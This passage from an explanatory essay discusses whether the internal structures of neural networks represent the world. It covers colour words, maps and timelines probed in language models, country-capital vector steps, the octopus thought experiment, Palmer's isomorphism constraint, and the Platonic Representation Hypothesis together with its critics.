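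The decimal circles do better, though they match the decimal system rather than the calendar. Every circle the model uses for addition has a period that divides 100, so numbers that differ by 100 fall on the same point of each circle. As one would expect from this overlap, when the researchers copied a total of 14 into an ordinary sum, the model sometimes answered "114". The line-length curves also pass, because the model aligns a count with a width by a rotation, which would be impossible if it stored each as a single number.

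The verdict still depends on holding the model's weights fixed. More training could replace the circles with something else, just as a programmer could change the formula behind Kosslyn's grid.

### More than one method at a time

A single grade can't describe a whole model, because models often do the same task in several ways. According to Queloz and Beckmann, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths. One produces a rough total near 92, and the other uses the final digits to determine that the total ends in 5. Together they give 95. The last-digit path has a cyclic structure, since digits start again after 9, but the estimating path does not.

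Small networks differ from one another too. Kantamneni and Tegmark mention that some of those trained on cyclic addition use a rival to the Clock method called "Pizza". They also cite a study that attributes arithmetic in large models to a collection of rules of thumb rather than a single procedure.

A model can have more than one way to do a task, which makes experiments harder to interpret. Researchers searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections that could do a given task alone, and found several sets that hardly overlapped. When others suppressed an attention head that GPT-2 uses to fill in a name, heads in later layers took over. If someone erased a model's circle of weekdays and its answers stayed the same, the model might never have used the circle, or it might have switched to another method.

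## Colours, cities and dates in language models: does text-trained structure reach the world?

A language model's circle of weekdays matches the week, but it also matches how people use the names of the days. The statistics of that usage alone can produce a circle, so it is unclear which of the two the circle represents. The same doubt arises for things that don't depend on what anyone writes. Between 2021 and 2023, three studies found that language models arrange the names of colours, cities, historical figures and capitals in patterns that match the things themselves. These models had learned only from text, so philosophers disagree about whether the patterns represent the world or only the words.

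### Eighteen colour words

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, asked whether text is enough for a model to arrange colour words the way people see colours. They represented the colours in CIELAB, a space with axes for lightness, green to red, and blue to yellow, in which distance approximates how different two colours look. In an earlier survey, 51 people had each named 330 colour samples. The researchers took the 18 most common names and averaged the coordinates of the samples given each name. To represent the words, they recorded activations from three language models (BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA) as the models processed sentences such as "the skirt is red".

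Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, lets researchers relate a colour's three coordinates to hundreds of activations, even though the two can't be compared directly. Like Shepard and Chipman's second-order isomorphism, it compares similarities with similarities. The researcher measures how similar each pair of items is in each space, then checks how well the two lists of similarities agree. Here is an example with three colours and invented numbers.

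| Pair | Similarity of the colours | Similarity of the words' activations |
|---|---|---|
| red, orange | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| red, blue | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| orange, blue | 0.05 | 0.85 |

Only the order within each column matters. Both columns rank red and orange above each of the other pairs, which makes two agreements. They disagree about whether red and blue are more alike than orange and blue. Kendall's τ, the score that Abdou and colleagues used, is

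τ = (agreements − disagreements) / comparisons = (2 − 1) / 3 ≈ 0.33.

A perfect match scores 1, a complete reversal scores −1, and unrelated lists score about 0.

The eighteen colour words form 153 pairs. The best layers of BERT and ELECTRA scored 0.24 and 0.23, so about 62% of the comparisons agreed, ignoring ties. The match is loose but unlikely to be chance, and it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours. Like the judgements about the shapes of American states, this result does not settle the grade of the match.

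Much simpler methods did almost as well. FastText, a set of word embeddings, scored 0.23. A count of which words occur within three places of each colour word, adjusted for how common the words are, scored 0.17. Abdou and colleagues concluded that language models encode the structure of colour markedly better than such counts do, but BERT scored only slightly higher than fastText on this test.

Larger versions of BERT matched the colours better, with top scores rising from 0.08 for the smallest to 0.24 for the largest. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that larger models can look better aligned simply because they offer more opportunities for an accidental match. When a model has more layers, for instance, a researcher has more scores to pick the best from. That can't be the whole explanation, since the average across layers also rose, from 0.04 to 0.19.

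The match also depended on how people use each word. Colour words that describe many different things matched better than those that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" or "Black Death". One would expect this if the models learned the structure of colour from patterns of use.

### A map and a timeline

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave the Llama-2 language models the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures, and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude and each person's year of death. They scored the probes by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. On names the probes had not seen, the largest model's probes scored 0.91 for places and 0.84 for years of death. The score for places within New York City was much lower, at 0.36.

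They also described how the map could be an illusion. Suppose a model has one direction in its activation space for "in France" and another for "in Japan", but nothing about where either country is. A probe trained on French and Japanese towns can learn to output 47 degrees north for the first direction and 36 for the second. It will then place new French towns roughly correctly, even though the model represents only each town's country and the probe supplies the latitude.

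To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark withheld one country at a time while training the probe. They measured error as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to a place's true location than its own prediction was. This share averaged 7% in normal training and 16% for places in a withheld country, against 50% for random guessing. The probes tended to put a withheld country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong spot. The researchers called this weak evidence for a real map, since internal directions representing larger regions could produce the same result.

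*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) measured how much of the result requires a language model. The table compares Llama-2-7B with two kinds of fixed vectors. One averages the vectors of the words in a name. The other gives each Wikipedia article its own vector, based on the words around links to it and on the articles it is linked with.

| Source of the vectors | R² for latitude and longitude | Median error for places | R² for year of death |
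|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the name | 0.48 and 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia article | 0.79 and 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 and 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

The comparison favours the article vectors, because each is already tied to the right person or place, whereas Llama has to infer which one is meant from the name. Even so, the article vectors recover most of the map and nearly all of the timeline without any processing of the name in context. Mundane clues to location include British spellings such as "organising", whose vectors are closer to those of eastern place names, and the names of American universities, whose vectors are closer to those of western ones.

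A high R² also does not require knowing where places lie within a country. Guessing the average latitude of places in each place's country would give an R² of 0.96 for latitude. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was only 0.35 for Llama, though well above the 0.06 for word vectors. When Barenholtz withheld one continent at a time, the predictions from every source were worse than guessing the average.

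One of Barenholtz's results supports the view that Llama has a real map. Barenholtz removed everything in Llama's activations that a country label could predict, then trained a new probe on the remainder. Within countries, the new probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.55 with the true latitudes. Llama therefore has some geographic information finer than countries, which the first probe mostly didn't use. Barenholtz claims only that accurate probes can't show that language models have a model of the world, not that they lack one.

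Text can encode the layout of places for the same reason that it encodes the months as a circle. The proof by Karkada and colleagues also applies to places that are mentioned together at a rate that depends only on the distance between them. It implies that a linear probe can recover the places' coordinates from the lowest-frequency waves in the embeddings. They found roughly the predicted patterns for the 48 contiguous US states in both word embeddings and a large language model.

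None of these results shows that a model uses its map or timeline. But Gurnee and Tegmark found one unit in Llama-2-7B whose activation tends to rise with the release date of songs, films and books. They gave the model a work's title and creator, ended the prompt by saying it was written in "19", and fixed the unit at different values. The predicted decade changed in all three of their examples. The order of positions along a line is transitive and asymmetric by nature, as "later than" is, so this may be a natural isomorphism in Palmer's sense. But any order that dates have in text is also transitive and asymmetric, so we can't tell from the grade whether the unit tracks dates or the words that go with them.

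### From a country to its capital

Simple word embeddings already contained a regular relation between countries and capitals. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) reported that subtracting the vector for "France" from the vector for "Paris" and adding the vector for "Italy" gives a vector close to the one for "Rome". In an invented two-dimensional example, France is at (2, 1) and Paris is at (2, 4), so the step from country to capital is (0, 3). If Poland is at (5, 1), the same step leads to (5, 4), where Warsaw should be.

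Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found that a version of GPT-2 takes such steps. They told the model that Paris is the capital of France and asked for the capital of Poland. In the middle layers, the most likely next word according to the activations was "Poland". After one layer added a vector, it was "Warsaw".

The researchers saved this vector and used it to replace the output of part of several late layers while the model processed other text, such as the words "table mug free China" repeated over and over. This text doesn't mention capitals, but "Beijing" became the model's top prediction. Across the countries and territories they tested, the intervention raised the right capital from about tenth place to third on average, and to first place in 21.3% of cases. It had no real effect in about 37% of cases, and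 the researchers suspect that the model had never learned many of those capitals well. Sometimes the model predicted the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. A vector that changed words to upper case was more reliable, with no effect in only 4% of cases.

This match arguably belongs to the natural grade. Adding the same vector to two different points always gives two different points, so the operation is inherently one-to-one. The relation between countries and capitals is also one-to-one, with few exceptions. Merullo and colleagues found no sign that the model uses vector addition for relations in which several things share an answer. The constraint isn't strict, because the model still has to convert the resulting point into a word, and two nearby points can produce the same word.

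### The octopus on the telegraph line

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a thought experiment to argue that a system trained only on text can't learn what words mean. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. Its replies may be sensible, but it has never come across a coconut, so it has no way to connect the signal "coconut" with one. Bender and Koller think a language model is in the same position.

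Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, examines whether structural correspondences could let a text-only system like the octopus represent the real world. He assumes that a structural correspondence can make something a representation if the system exploits it. He considers only models that receive and produce text, not those with access to images or robots.

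He argues that finding a match between a model and the world is not enough. The match could be a coincidence, since correspondences are so easy to find, or it could be a by-product. People use "turquoise" and "navy" in ways that partly reflect how the colours look. If a model picks up those patterns of use and relies on them, its activations will also match the colours, even though the model doesn't rely on that match. The results for fastText, and Barenholtz's for fixed vectors, make the by-product explanation a serious possibility.

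Williams therefore asks for evidence that the model exploits its match with the world. On Shea's account, a model does this only if it is sensitive to the internal relation and its success depends on the match.

Williams takes the capital-city experiment as suggestive evidence of sensitivity. If the model finds the step from "France" to "Paris" and applies the same step to "Poland", a relation between two points affects its answer. He admits that this interpretation goes beyond what Merullo and colleagues showed, since they inserted a ready-made vector and did not establish how the model arrives at it. He also notes that evidence of sensitivity to one relation isn't evidence of sensitivity to others. A model could be sensitive to steps between points without being sensitive to distances, which the colour study measured.

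Sensitivity alone doesn't determine what a structure represents. Distances in the activity of a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain relied on these internal distances, their match with the asteroids wouldn't explain how the frog catches flies. The octopus example raises a similar problem for language models. If a model's only task is to turn text into text, it isn't clear how cities could matter to its success.

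### If Poland moved its capital

The answer depends on how we describe the model's task. When someone asks a model for the capital of Poland, the task could be to give a true answer or only to produce the words most likely to come next. Normally "Warsaw" does both. Williams separates the two by imagining that Poland makes Kraków its capital, the news spreads slowly, and nobody retrains the model. Most people still write that the capital is Warsaw, so the model's answer, "Warsaw", is now false but still the most likely to come next.

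| Task | Success before the move | Success after the move |
|---|---|---|
| Produce the most likely next word | yes | yes |
| Give the true capital | yes | no |

A language model's step from "Poland" to "Warsaw" matches both the political facts and the way people write. If Poland moved its capital and people kept writing as before, the step would match only the way people write. The model would still predict words equally well, which suggests that matching the facts did not explain its earlier success at prediction. But it would fail at giving true answers about the capital, because it would no longer match the facts.

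Williams decides which task a model has by looking at its history. An outcome counts as success if outcomes of that kind helped to establish the behaviour through natural selection, through keeping the system in existence, or through learning from feedback. Frogs acquired the habit of snapping at small dark flying things because those things were usually flies, so a frog that catches something inedible has failed, even if its catch was small, dark and flying.

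Language models first learn by predicting the next piece of a text. The training algorithm compares each prediction with the actual continuation and adjusts the weights to make that continuation more likely, whether or not it is true. For a model with only this training, success therefore means predicting likely words, although true answers are often likely ones.

Many models then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Reviewers choose between pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their choices, and developers use its scores to train the language model further. If reviewers reject an answer because it is false, its falsehood has helped to shape the model's behaviour. Williams concludes that such a model can have the task of giving true answers. If it does, answering "Warsaw" after the move would be a failure.

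This verdict is less clear when we consider the reviewers, because most people in Williams's story haven't heard the news and reviewers would probably approve of "Warsaw" too. Williams can reply that his account concerns the past, when reviewers mostly approved of true answers because they knew or could check the facts. This reply works for capitals. But where reviewers share a mistaken belief, feedback trains the model to agree with them, and it is harder to say that the model's task is to give the truth.

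### Separating facts from word statistics

Knowing what task a model was trained on does not tell us which correspondence it exploits. Williams points out that even a model trained only to predict words might use facts. To continue a text by someone who is bad at geography, it might start with a country's true capital and then distort the answer. Conversely, a model trained to give true answers might rely entirely on which words tend to occur together.

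He proposes an experiment on cases where facts and word statistics diverge. People probably mention Australia together with Sydney more often than with Canberra, and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with Abuja. A researcher could adjust a model's activations to fit either the true capitals or the more frequent pairs more closely, and see which adjustment improves the output more. Improvement must mean more probable text for a model trained only on prediction, and a higher proportion of true answers for one trained with feedback.

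In the closest experiment that Williams discusses, Chen and colleagues (2023) used probes to find directions for latitude and longitude in two language models. When they pushed a city's activations away from its true coordinates, the models got much worse at naming its country. Pushing them towards the true coordinates helped only a little. This is evidence that the models use something in those directions. But these models had only learned to predict text, so by Williams's standard Chen and colleagues should have measured how probable the answers were, not whether they were true. They also didn't test the rival possibility that the models' representations match word statistics.

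A network trained on simulated taxi rides, not ordinary text, has since provided a more detailed example. Vafa and colleagues had reconstructed a map of Manhattan from such a network's routes and found impossible streets and flyovers. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map in the activations of the version trained on random routes, from which they could identify nearly all of Manhattan's intersections. When they changed the taxi's represented position to an intersection next to its destination, the network usually predicted the turn that led there. This worked at least once for 99.3% of the intersections they could test.

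The network also has a circular "compass" that encodes the direction of the destination. Without it, the taxi still made legal turns but had great trouble reaching distant places. Beckmann and colleagues explain the impossible streets by the way the network stores its map, with thousands of intersections sharing a small part of the activation space. When the taxi has already travelled a long way but is still far from its destination, the signal for its position becomes weak, and the network can mistake one intersection for another. Strengthening the signal prevented many of the illegal turns. The network had a good map but was losing its place on it, so the incoherent map that Vafa and colleagues drew from its routes misrepresented what it had learned.

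Beckmann and colleagues argue that the network meets both the structure and exploitation requirements, citing Williams for the second. Their interventions show that the map affects the network's turns and helps it reach its destinations, but this doesn't answer the question the Polish example raises. If the city closed a street tomorrow, the network could go on predicting simulated rides perfectly, just as a text predictor can go on outputting "Warsaw". There is no gap like the one between Sydney and Canberra, because the street plan itself produced the sequences. The network's geometry also reflects its training task. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar representations, more so than intersections that are close together in the city.

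*Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses the worry about familiar word associations. It reports that language models could infer unstated relations even when the researchers replaced familiar names with new ones. By changing the models' internal states, the researchers also found evidence that the models represent the structure of the relations separately from the names. A model can't have learned which words usually accompany a name it has never seen, so it must be able to represent a structure without relying on such associations. But a structure that it can attach to any set of names is not yet about particular things, so the study leaves open how a model's map of Europe could be about Europe.

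### Readier and more cautious views

Some philosophers are readier than Williams to say that language models represent the world. Anders Søgaard answers the octopus argument by pointing to the structural correspondences. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that large language models meet key conditions of several leading theories of representation, including those based on information, causes, structure and biological function. They conclude that the models have robust internal representations. They hold that a mind also requires stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence inconclusive on whether the models have minds.

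Williams's argument counts against relying on structure alone, because the same structure can fit both the world and the text. A theory can also draw on how a state came about. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière require that a state carry information about something in the world, perhaps through a long chain of causes, and that it have a suitable history of selection. They think feedback training can provide this history and, in limited domains, so can learning to predict text. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) explains that, on their view, a model needs more than relations among words but doesn't need direct contact with things.

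Williams sees a difficulty for any theory that relies on such a chain, because people often write about things that are absent, imaginary or in the future. The word "coconut" is therefore a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. This objection is weaker for capitals. People usually write that Warsaw is the capital of Poland because it is, and if Kraków replaced it for good, the texts would eventually change.

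*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that language models learn patterns in human language about the world, not patterns in the world itself. People can compare a sentence with the facts, but a model that works only with text can't. This fairly describes how the models get their information, but it doesn't follow that every structure they build from it is only about language. The experiment that Williams proposes could find a case where a model relies on the facts even though the wording suggests something different.

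*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) makes a more general objection that no such experiment could answer. It holds that meaning comes from a social practice of giving and assessing reasons, so a world model, however detailed, has significance only through human interpretation. This may be right about what a model's sentences mean. It is less convincing about internal states, because the taxi network uses its map to choose turns whether or not anyone interprets it. The network's success needs explaining, and Williams thinks representations have to provide this kind of explanation.

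### What colour similarities can't reveal

The similarities among colours also raise the question of whether two people see the same colour when they look at the same object. John Locke suggested in the seventeenth century that they might see different colours and never find out. Palmer, who had distinguished the three grades of isomorphism in 1978, examined this possibility in *Color, Consciousness, and the Isomorphism Constraint* (1999).

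Palmer argued that the most familiar version, in which one person experiences the rainbow in reverse, would be detectable. Most people can pick out a red that contains no trace of another colour, but violet looks to them like a mixture of red and blue. Someone who experienced violet where others experience red would say that even the purest red looked mixed. But colour space has other symmetries, and Palmer found three exchanges of colours that might go unnoticed, depending on how much weight one gives to certain colour categories. One swaps red with green and leaves the other basic colours unchanged.

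Palmer derived the isomorphism constraint from this. Behaviour can establish how a person's colour experiences relate to one another, such as which look alike and which look mixed, but not what the experiences themselves are like. Newman had made a similar point about knowing only the structure of the unperceived world. Palmer thought that biological interventions on a single person were the most promising way to make progress, but that objective knowledge of someone else's experience appeared impossible.

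The constraint concerns what an experience is like, while Williams asks what a language model's internal states are about. Two people whose experiences of red and green were swapped relative to each other could both correctly represent a tomato as red. A language model might represent orange as closer to red than to blue without experiencing any colour. Coelho Mollo and Millière also stress that a system can have states with representational content without being conscious.

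Palmer's isomorphism constraint presupposes that two sets of experiences could have all the same relations and still differ in quality. In *Logical possibility and the isomorphism constraint*, a commentary on Palmer's article, Harrison (1999) argues that this is not logically possible, because nobody can coherently specify such a case. If Harrison is right, there is no such difference that behaviour fails to reveal.

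A defender of Palmer could try to specify, within a single life, a difference between experiences that their relations don't capture. If red and green exchanged their looks overnight, a woman might wake to find that tomatoes look the way grass used to. Her new experiences would have the same relations to one another as her old ones, but she could tell the difference, though only by comparing the new experiences with her memories. Two people can't compare their experiences this way because they have no shared memory.

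## Different models with matching structure: what agreement between networks shows about the world

Language models arrange colour words roughly as people see the colours. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) obtained a similar arrangement from photographs alone, by counting how often colours occur within four pixels of each other. They see this as one case of a general trend in which networks trained on different data for different purposes increasingly arrange the same items in similar ways. They think this happens because the networks are all approaching the same statistical model of reality.

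The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of objects outside. In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), Phillip Isola, the senior researcher, said that language and vision models align because "they're both shadows of the same world".

### Counting shared neighbours

Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and gave the pictures to vision models and their captions to language models. For each picture, they listed the ten others with the most similar activations in the vision model. They did the same for its caption in the language model. If three of the ten pictures belong to captions on the second list, the item scores 0.3. The score for two models is the average over all items:

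score = average of (neighbours on both lists) / 10.

They calculated this for every pairing of a layer in one model with a layer in the other, and kept the highest result.

Two unrelated layers would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01. The highest score in the main comparison was 0.16, so even the best-matched models shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. But language models that were better at predicting text tended to share more neighbours with the vision models. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 indicates a poor match or a strong one obscured by noise.

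Huh and colleagues compared which ten items each model places nearest to a given item. This relation is easy to match because it ignores how far away the ten are and how the other 1,013 items are arranged. They had first tried centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all the similarities at once, but found only a very weak trend. They argued that two models need not agree on exactly how similar an orange is to Bill Gates.

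### An idealised argument for agreement

They also proved that certain networks would converge in a simplified world, where every event has exactly one picture and one word. The networks learn to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs. The best way to do this is to make the similarity of two observations equal, up to a constant, to

log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) × *P*(*b*))],

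the logarithm of how many times more often they occur together than chance would predict.

Suppose that out of 1,000 moments, 100 have rain, 50 have an umbrella and 40 have both. We would expect 100 × 50 / 1,000 = 5 moments with both by chance, so the ratio of actual to expected is 8. If every rain event has its own picture and its own word, counting pictures gives the same ratio as counting words, and a network trained on the pictures learns the same similarities as one trained on the words.

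The proof fails if one word covers several events. Suppose it snows in another 100 moments, which include the remaining 10 with umbrellas. The ratio for snow and umbrellas is 2. If the only word for either kind of weather is "wet", the ratio for "wet" and "umbrella" is 50/10 = 5, which matches neither the ratio for rain nor the one for snow. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that models may align only as far as their inputs share information. For example, a caption can't convey everything about watching an eclipse, and a photograph can't easily convey a belief in freedom of speech.

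### What later tests found

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can score higher on similarity measures by chance. With *n* items, any two unrelated units have a small chance correlation, whose square averages about 1/(*n* − 1). Measures such as CKA add up these squares, so the chance correlations don't cancel out, and wider layers have more pairs of units to add. Depth adds to the problem by giving more pairs of layers to choose from, with 144 for two 12-layer models and 2,304 for two 48-layer models.

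To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that pictures no longer matched their captions, then repeated the calculation, including the choice of the best layers. They counted only the part of the real score that exceeded what shuffling could produce. The correlation between a language model's ability and its alignment with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when alignment was measured by CKA, but stayed near 0.85 when it was measured by shared neighbours. Chance therefore explains much of the CKA trend but not the shared-neighbour trend. They concluded that networks increasingly agree on which items are near each other, but not on the distances. They regard this as a refinement of the original hypothesis and named it after Aristotle.

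Even the agreement on neighbours may be coarse. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. In a collection of millions, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model can find a caption naming the same make. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that the agreement between vision and language models on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of vision models or pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections. When the neighbours compared always made up 1% of the collection, the score for text and images held steady. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions improved the match only up to about 100 to 250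 words.

Other researchers have disputed parts of both criticisms. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, connected all the items in each model by the shortest possible set of links. More capable models increasingly agreed on which items to link, even after correction for chance, which suggests that the agreement extends beyond neighbourhoods. The agreement weakened as the links were required to have more similar lengths. But Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so this test mostly repeats the earlier one. They also showed that Gröger's correction can remove a trend because of how it treats the choice of the best layers. Koepke's larger collections, they found, lower the score at least partly by testing shorter distances. They think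 it is still an open question whether whole arrangements are converging.

The quality of the captions matters too. Koepke and colleagues found that recent language models no longer followed the original trend on Wikipedia captions. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, recovered a clearer trend with detailed, human-written captions. Language models' scores on a general knowledge test had a correlation of 0.66 with their alignment to a vision model, compared with 0.46 for Wikipedia captions. The correlation was still 0.59 after they shortened the detailed captions to a tenth of their length. The best alignment scores between text and images were above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind of data.

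Much of this dispute concerns which relation to compare. Shi and colleagues rank the measures by strictness. A full set of distances determines the order of the distances, which determines each item's neighbours, but neighbours don't determine distances. This ranking concerns how much structure two models share, while Palmer's grades concern where the constraints on a representation come from.

### Matching without a dictionary

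Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, survey evidence from text, images, sound and brain recordings, and argue that their structures are nearly isomorphic. In some of the studies, a linear transformation turns one set of representations into another. For example, researchers fitted a linear map between GPT-2's activations and recordings from a language area of the brain, and it predicted the brain's responses to words not used to fit the map.

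The most impressive studies use no paired examples. One group matched ten categories of pictures with their ten names, using only the similarities within each set. There are millions of ways to pair them, and in the best cases the group got every pair right. Unlike the scrambled pairings in the music class, this match isn't trivial, because the researchers fixed the relation on both sides in advance. In a harder test, the same group sorted 51.1% of pictures into the correct category out of ten, compared with 10% for guessing.

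"Nearly isomorphic" is too strong for some of the other results. When researchers compared how similar words were to each other in people's brain responses and in two language models, the average correlations were only 0.057 and 0.086. A successful linear map between two spaces also doesn't show that their distances match, because the map can stretch a space.

### Two copies of a faulty survey

Suppose four villages lie along a road in the order Alder, Birch, Cedar, Dell. A surveyor mixes up the middle two and records Alder, Cedar, Birch, Dell. Two mapmakers who have never met copy the survey, one at twice the scale of the other. In their first copies, one also swaps Alder and Cedar, and the other swaps Birch and Dell. Their later copies keep the survey's order exactly. The table shows how many of the six pairs of villages match in order.

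| Copies | First map and second map | Each map and the road |
|---|---|---|
| Careless | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Careful | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

As the mapmakers improve, their maps become more accurate and more alike. But the maps converge on the survey rather than the road, and someone who saw only the maps could not tell which of the two they matched.

In Palmer's terms, each map and each network is a representing world. If two networks are both isomorphic to the world in the same respect, they are isomorphic to each other, because one can go from the first network to the world and from there to the second. But two networks can match each other perfectly while neither matches the world.

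The match between two representations can also differ in grade from their match with the world. The match between the two maps is physical, since greater length on one corresponds to greater length on the other, and it would be physical even if the surveyor had invented the villages. Likewise, if the distances in two networks' activation spaces were proportional, the match between those spaces would be physical, but each network's match with the world could still be only functional.

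Disagreement can be more informative than agreement. If two maps put Birch and Cedar in different orders, at least one of them is wrong about the road. But if two networks disagree about which of Koepke's cars are alike, both may be right, because one may preserve similarity in pose and the other similarity in make.

### Where the agreement could come from

Networks trained on the same data could agree because of quirks in that data. As Quanta Magazine explains, agreement between networks trained on different kinds of data is better evidence of something beyond the data. But pictures and captions are not independent, because people usually write a caption while looking at the picture. Alexei Efros, who worked on the study with Koepke and had advised three of the four researchers behind the hypothesis, points out that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contained very similar information by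 design.

A shared design can also produce agreement between networks. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) studied networks that predict how a scene will change, each built on a different vision model. Those built on transformers became more alike during training, while one built on an older design, ResNet, remained unlike the others.

A third possible source of agreement is human description. Ramidi and Scharp note that cameras record the light that human eyes can see, usually from human eye level, and that people decide what to photograph. They also give the example of dragons. The word is close to "serpent" and "monster" in English models, its translation has similar neighbours in Portuguese ones, and pictures of dragons resemble pictures of serpents and monsters. Dragons don't exist, so this agreement can't come from the animals themselves. If stories and pictures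 of dragons count as part of reality, the models agree about human culture rather than about an animal.

Ramidi and Scharp think different models agree because things that people experience together leave similar patterns in texts, images and recordings, and the models pick up these patterns. This connects the shared structure to the world through human experience. They reject only the claim that this structure reveals the fundamental structure of reality. Huh and colleagues' references to Plato suggest that claim, but their proof concerns only the statistics of events and doesn't require it.

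### Success at many tasks

The defenders' best reply to the map example is that networks have to do more than copy. Huh and colleagues argue that fewer representations can support many tasks than can support only a few. In the example, customers who only want to know which villages are on the road will never notice the surveyor's mistake, but customers who walk from Alder to Birch will, so mapmakers who must satisfy both have to correct it. Huh and colleagues also argue that larger networks are better at finding a good solution and that training favours simple ones.

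This is a good reason to expect shared errors to disappear where they cause failures. It is a weaker reason where the tasks contain the same errors as the data. In Williams's story about Poland's capital, every model that predicts people's text well will still represent Warsaw as the capital after the capital has moved. Training on more of the same text would strengthen the agreement.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* therefore proposes that researchers ask what the matching activations do in a particular task. It draws on a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If dogs cause a certain internal state, but so do horses in poor light, the causes alone don't determine whether the state represents dogs or "dogs or horses in poor light". Finding the same state in a second model doesn't help, because that model may also respond to horses in poor light. Researchers have to find out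 which later steps use the state, and whether the model succeeds because a dog is there or fails because the animal is a horse.

There is some evidence that researchers can use the matches between models to connect them. Huh and colleagues cite a study in which a single linear layer connected a vision model to a language model well enough for the pair to describe pictures and answer questions about them. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, simple transformations between networks recovered their performance at planning. But these results don't show that either network relied on its own match with the world. To show that, researchers need experiments like those on the Othello network, where changing the represented board changed the predicted moves.

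Defenders can also check the shared structure against evidence from outside the networks. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* describes seven models of how atoms interact. The models differ in design and data, but they arrange atoms and their surroundings in similar ways, and the shared arrangement preserves trends across the periodic table. Chemists had found those trends by experiment long before, so the trends provide an independent check. Such models usually learn from quantum-mechanical calculations, however, so an error common to those calculations could still appear in all seven.
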